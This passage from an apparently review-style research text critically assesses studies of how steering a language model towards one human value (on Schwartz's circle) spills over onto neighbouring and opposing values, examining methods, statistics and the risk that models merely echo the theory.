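The weak prediction holds well on average, but in two cases steering towards a value also raised its opposite. Both cases involve security and self-direction. Steering towards security raised self-direction by 0.84, more than it raised security itself (0.56), and steering towards self-direction raised security by 0.39. The researchers did not include this pair in their list. Steering towards tradition also lowered benevolence, its neighbour on the circle, by 0.75.

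Some values moved in much the same way whichever value was targeted. Security, for example, rose under seven of the nine instructions that targeted other values. Steering towards benevolence raised security by 1.08 and benevolence by only 0.11. Han and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4o does not understand benevolence deeply. A simpler possibility is that benevolence had little room to rise, because it was already GPT-4o's highest value. These tendencies don't create the trend in the table, because each value appears equally often at every distance.

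The scores are centered on the model's average answer, so each fall is relative to that average. Universalism probably did fall in absolute terms under the power instruction, because otherwise GPT-4o's average answer would have had to increase by a large amount, at least 1.10 points on a six-point scale. The average fall of 0.18 for opposites is less certain, because a rise of 0.2 points in the average answer would be enough to explain it.

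Some of the rise among neighbouring values comes from the benchmark itself, because neighbours can share items. For example, if steering makes GPT-4o agree more with the advice to contact family and old friends, the scores for achievement and power both go up. Opposing values rarely share items, so shared items do not explain why their scores fell. The test also covers only one model, and Han and colleagues give no margins of error for the changes.

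### Transfer between twenty steering vectors

Unlike an instruction, a steering vector does not name a value. *Steering Geometry*, which compared the directions of value vectors with the circle, also tested how steering with them affects other values. Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards each of twenty values in turn and tested it on held-out questions about the other nineteen. Each question offered one answer that expresses the value being tested and one that does not. The researchers measured how much steering changed the share of value-expressing answers, which gave 380 changes for each method. They held out a tenth of the 200 examples per value, so each test had about 20 questions, and a single different answer shifts the result by about 5 percentage points.

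Some vectors affect every value strongly, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. To remove both effects, the researchers subtracted the average of each row and each column from the table of changes. The invented example below uses four values in circular order, so stimulation is opposite tradition and achievement is opposite benevolence. Each cell gives the raw change in percentage points, with the adjusted change in brackets.

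| Steered towards | Stimulation | Achievement | Tradition | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | | +12 (+2) | +6 (−4) | +12 (+2) |
| Achievement | +8 (+2) | | +8 (+2) | +2 (−4) |
| Tradition | +3 (−4) | +9 (+2) | | +9 (+2) |
| Benevolence | +8 (+2) | +2 (−4) | +8 (+2) | |

The first row averages 10, and subtracting that average gives adjusted changes of +2, −4 and +2. The columns then average zero and need no further adjustment. Although every raw change is positive, the adjusted change for every pair of opposites is negative. If all the raw changes were 20 points lower, every value would have fallen, but the adjusted table would be the same.

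The main score multiplies each adjusted change by the cosine of the angle between the two values, then averages the results. In the example, neighbours are 90 degrees apart, so their cosine is zero and they contribute nothing. Each of the four changes in opposites contributes −4 × −1 = 4, so the average over all 12 changes is 16/12, or 1.33. The score can therefore be positive even when no value has fallen.

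Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering a value suppresses the values opposed to it. Their scores support only the weak prediction, and the paper does not report the raw changes. They have released their code and data, so others could rerun the experiment to check whether the opposed values fell.

The results for the best methods support the weak prediction fairly strongly. The researchers averaged the adjusted changes at each of the ten possible distances and scored how consistently these averages declined with distance, with 1 meaning a decline at every step. The four methods that start from activations scored between .33 and .83 on the Qwen base model and between .43 and .99 on Llama 3.1 8B. The three output-based methods scored between .08 and .20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama. With ten distances, a score needs to be about .65 to pass the usual test of significance, so the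 lower scores are weak evidence even for the activation-based methods. The score also ignores the size of the declines, so very small ones would score as well as large ones.

Vectors that matched the circle better also tended to produce more circular spillover, with a correlation of .84 across 14 combinations of method and model. How much the vectors raised their target value correlated with circular spillover almost as strongly, at .78. With so few combinations, the difference is too small to show that a vector's direction predicts spillover better than its strength does.

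Overlapping labels may also account for some of the transfer to neighbours, because an argument labelled with both values could help build the benevolence vector and then appear in the test for universalism. The researchers repeated the comparison of directions on a sample with more single-label arguments, but they did not repeat the transfer test. A stricter transfer test would leave out any argument that also carries the steered value's label.

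### The Value Alignment Tax

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) proposes a measure of how much steering one value changes the others. Its data cover 264 everyday scenes in 12 countries. For each scene, a model wrote actions that express or suppress each of 56 specific values, such as wealth or politeness, which are grouped under Schwartz's ten broad values. This produced 29,568 actions. The tested models rated the actions from 1 to 5 before and after steering, and Chen and Shen converted the ratings to value scores between −1 and +1.

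For each sample s, the shift in value v is:

δₛ(v) = score after steering − score before steering

The researchers then calculate R(u, w), the rank correlation across samples between the shifts in two values, u and w. The tax on one value combines its correlations with all the others, and the system-level tax combines the correlations for all ten values:

tax(u) = √(sum of R(u, w)² over the other values w)

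system tax = √(sum of R(u, w)² over all pairs u, w / 10)

Squaring the correlations removes their signs, so a value whose shifts correlate at +.3 with one value and −.4 with another has the same tax, √(.09 + .16) = .5, as a value with correlations of +.3 and +.4. The tax doesn't show whether values support or oppose each other, so it tests neither prediction.

Keeping the signs would not fully solve this. If steering raises tradition by 0.4 in one scene and 0.1 in another, while stimulation rises by 0.1 and then 0.4, the shifts are negatively correlated even though both values rose both times. Chen and Shen also define a more useful quantity, the average shift in another value divided by the size of the change in the target:

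deviation(w) = average δ(w) / |change in target value|

This keeps the sign of each change and measures it from the unsteered model, so it could test the strong prediction directly. However, the results tables include only the change in the target value, the system tax and how unevenly that tax is spread across values.

The reported taxes are also very small. Read literally, the formula includes each value's correlation with itself, which is 1, and the system tax could never be below 1. The reported figures for prompting are between .09 and .15, so the researchers must have left those correlations out. That leaves 90 ordered pairs, and the typical correlation is then one third of the system tax:

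typical correlation = system tax × √(10/90)

A tax of .12 implies a typical correlation of .04, so shifts in one value explain less than 0.2% of the variation in shifts in another. With about 600 samples, chance alone would produce correlations of this size. The test set has 9,002 samples, but each action expresses or suppresses only one specific value, and it is unclear how many samples each correlation is based on.

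The tax also doesn't seem to depend on how much the target moved. With eight examples in the prompt, steering on hedonism produced a gain of 0.83 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and only 0.06 in GPT-4o-mini, but the system tax was 0.13 in both. Chen and Shen stress that similar gains can come with different taxes, but many of the differences are no larger than the 0.01 to 0.02 variation they found when they resampled the scenes.

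They also write that the tax recovers Schwartz's circle, because the values with high taxes lie close together. The values they name most often are security, conformity and tradition, which are neighbours on the circle. But three values picked at random from the ten would form an unbroken run one time in twelve, and a cluster of three is no evidence about the order of the other seven or about which values oppose each other.

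The account of training methods is inconsistent too. The text describes supervised fine-tuning as reaching higher gains, but also describes DPO's gains as comparable or higher, with a steeper tax. In the detailed results for suppressing power in Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning's best gain was 0.029 and DPO's was 0.125. Averages for other targets are mixed. Fine-tuning gained more on stimulation (0.253 against 0.081), and both methods moved security in the wrong direction.

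In one published example, steering a model away from power made its response less benevolent, although the circle predicts the opposite. Before steering, the model responded to a crowded health fair by guiding families to services and looking after children. Afterward, it chose to wait quietly and let families manage alone. Chen and Shen selected this example because the change was large, so it may not be typical, but it shows a practical risk. Helping people often involves taking charge, so an instruction against control can reduce both.

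### Causal graphs of a model's values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, estimated each model's own value structure instead of relying on Schwartz's circle. They used 17 values from ValueBench, including religiousness, resilience and social cynicism. Most of the 17 are not among Schwartz's basic values. Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B answered questions about these values while playing 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, and once with no role. The researchers also steered the models by amplifying 25 internal features found by a sparse autoencoder, one at a time.

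They fed the 2,525 value profiles to the Peter–Clark algorithm, which links two values only if their scores remain related after accounting for other values. This produces a causal graph, in which arrows run from each value to those it seems to influence. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory.

The researchers then steered the models with 25 new roles, or with the features, and tested them on new questions. If a graph is useful, the values it predicts will change should do so more often than the others.

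| Model and method | Own graph: expected to change | Own graph: not expected | Reference graph: expected to change | Reference graph: not expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The models' own graphs were useful in all four cases. The reference graph was worse than no graph, because the values it predicted would stay the same changed more often than those it predicted would change. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures still differ from human ones.

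That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The reference graph is GPT-4o's interpretation of the theory and contains no measurements of people. It also has arrows, whereas Schwartz's circle only describes which values go together and which conflict. The models' own graphs also had an advantage because they came from the same models and kinds of steering. The percentages count any change, up or down, so they can't show whether opposing values fell.

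A link between two values in the graph may not be causal, because changing the role may affect both. Role changes shifted an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. Amplifying one feature shifted only about four, so it is the more targeted method.

The researchers say the graphs help reduce unexpected side effects. The graphs do help predict which values will change, but roughly half of the values that should have stayed the same still changed. Using features instead of roles lowered that share only from 56% to 51% in Gemma and from 47% to 46% in Llama. An engineer could use a graph to decide which values to check after steering, but could not rely on the rest staying the same.

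### Whether models are repeating the theory

Schwartz's theory appears in hundreds of papers, and language models were probably trained on many of them. A model told to value security might rate stimulation low because it has learned that the theory places the two in conflict. A judge model could likewise give a low stimulation score to any text it classifies as expressing security. The results would then match the circle because the theory was in the training data. This explanation is narrower than the previous section's, in which models learn from ordinary writing which values go together.

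This explanation could most easily account for Rozen and colleagues' results. They gave the models an entire well-known questionnaire at once, along with a phrase from another questionnaire based on the same theory. They argue that the pattern emerged without explicit prompting and suggests that the models implicitly understand human values. They note that earlier studies of newspapers and social media found values in the text, but not necessarily the relations between them that the theory describes. But the training data also include papers that state those relations outright, so the models would not have had to infer them from newspapers or social media.

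The GPT-4o results are harder to explain this way. The prompt contained a definition close to Schwartz's, but no judge model scored the answers, and the benchmark's labels come from correlations that a reader would struggle to guess. GPT-4o also raised self-direction by 0.84 when told to value security, whereas a model that was repeating the theory should have lowered it.

Knowledge of the theory was even less likely to affect the transfer test, because its prompts did not ask the models to adopt a value, the models chose between two written answers, and the score was a simple count. Overlapping arguments are the more serious concern for that test.

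Judge models remain a problem for studies of free-form text. In *Value Faces*, automatic ratings of people's conversations followed the circle without any steering. Participants tended to agree when the system rated one value clearly above another, so the ratings were not just a product of the theory. But a steering study that uses such ratings should show some circular pattern from the scoring alone. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, by contrast, human readers saw a small rise in the target values and no average change in the others.

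Researchers could separate these explanations by adapting the random order of values that Yeste and Rosso used as a control. They could give a judge model a description of the theory with the values in the wrong order. If the measured spillover followed that order, it would be coming from the judge. They could also have the judge score one value at a time, without telling it the target value or mentioning the theory.

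The most informative test of a steered model would compare naming a value in the prompt with steering towards it unnamed, through examples or activations. If the model is repeating the theory, the circular pattern should be clear when the value is named and weak or absent otherwise. None of these studies makes that comparison on the same model with the same uncentered scores.
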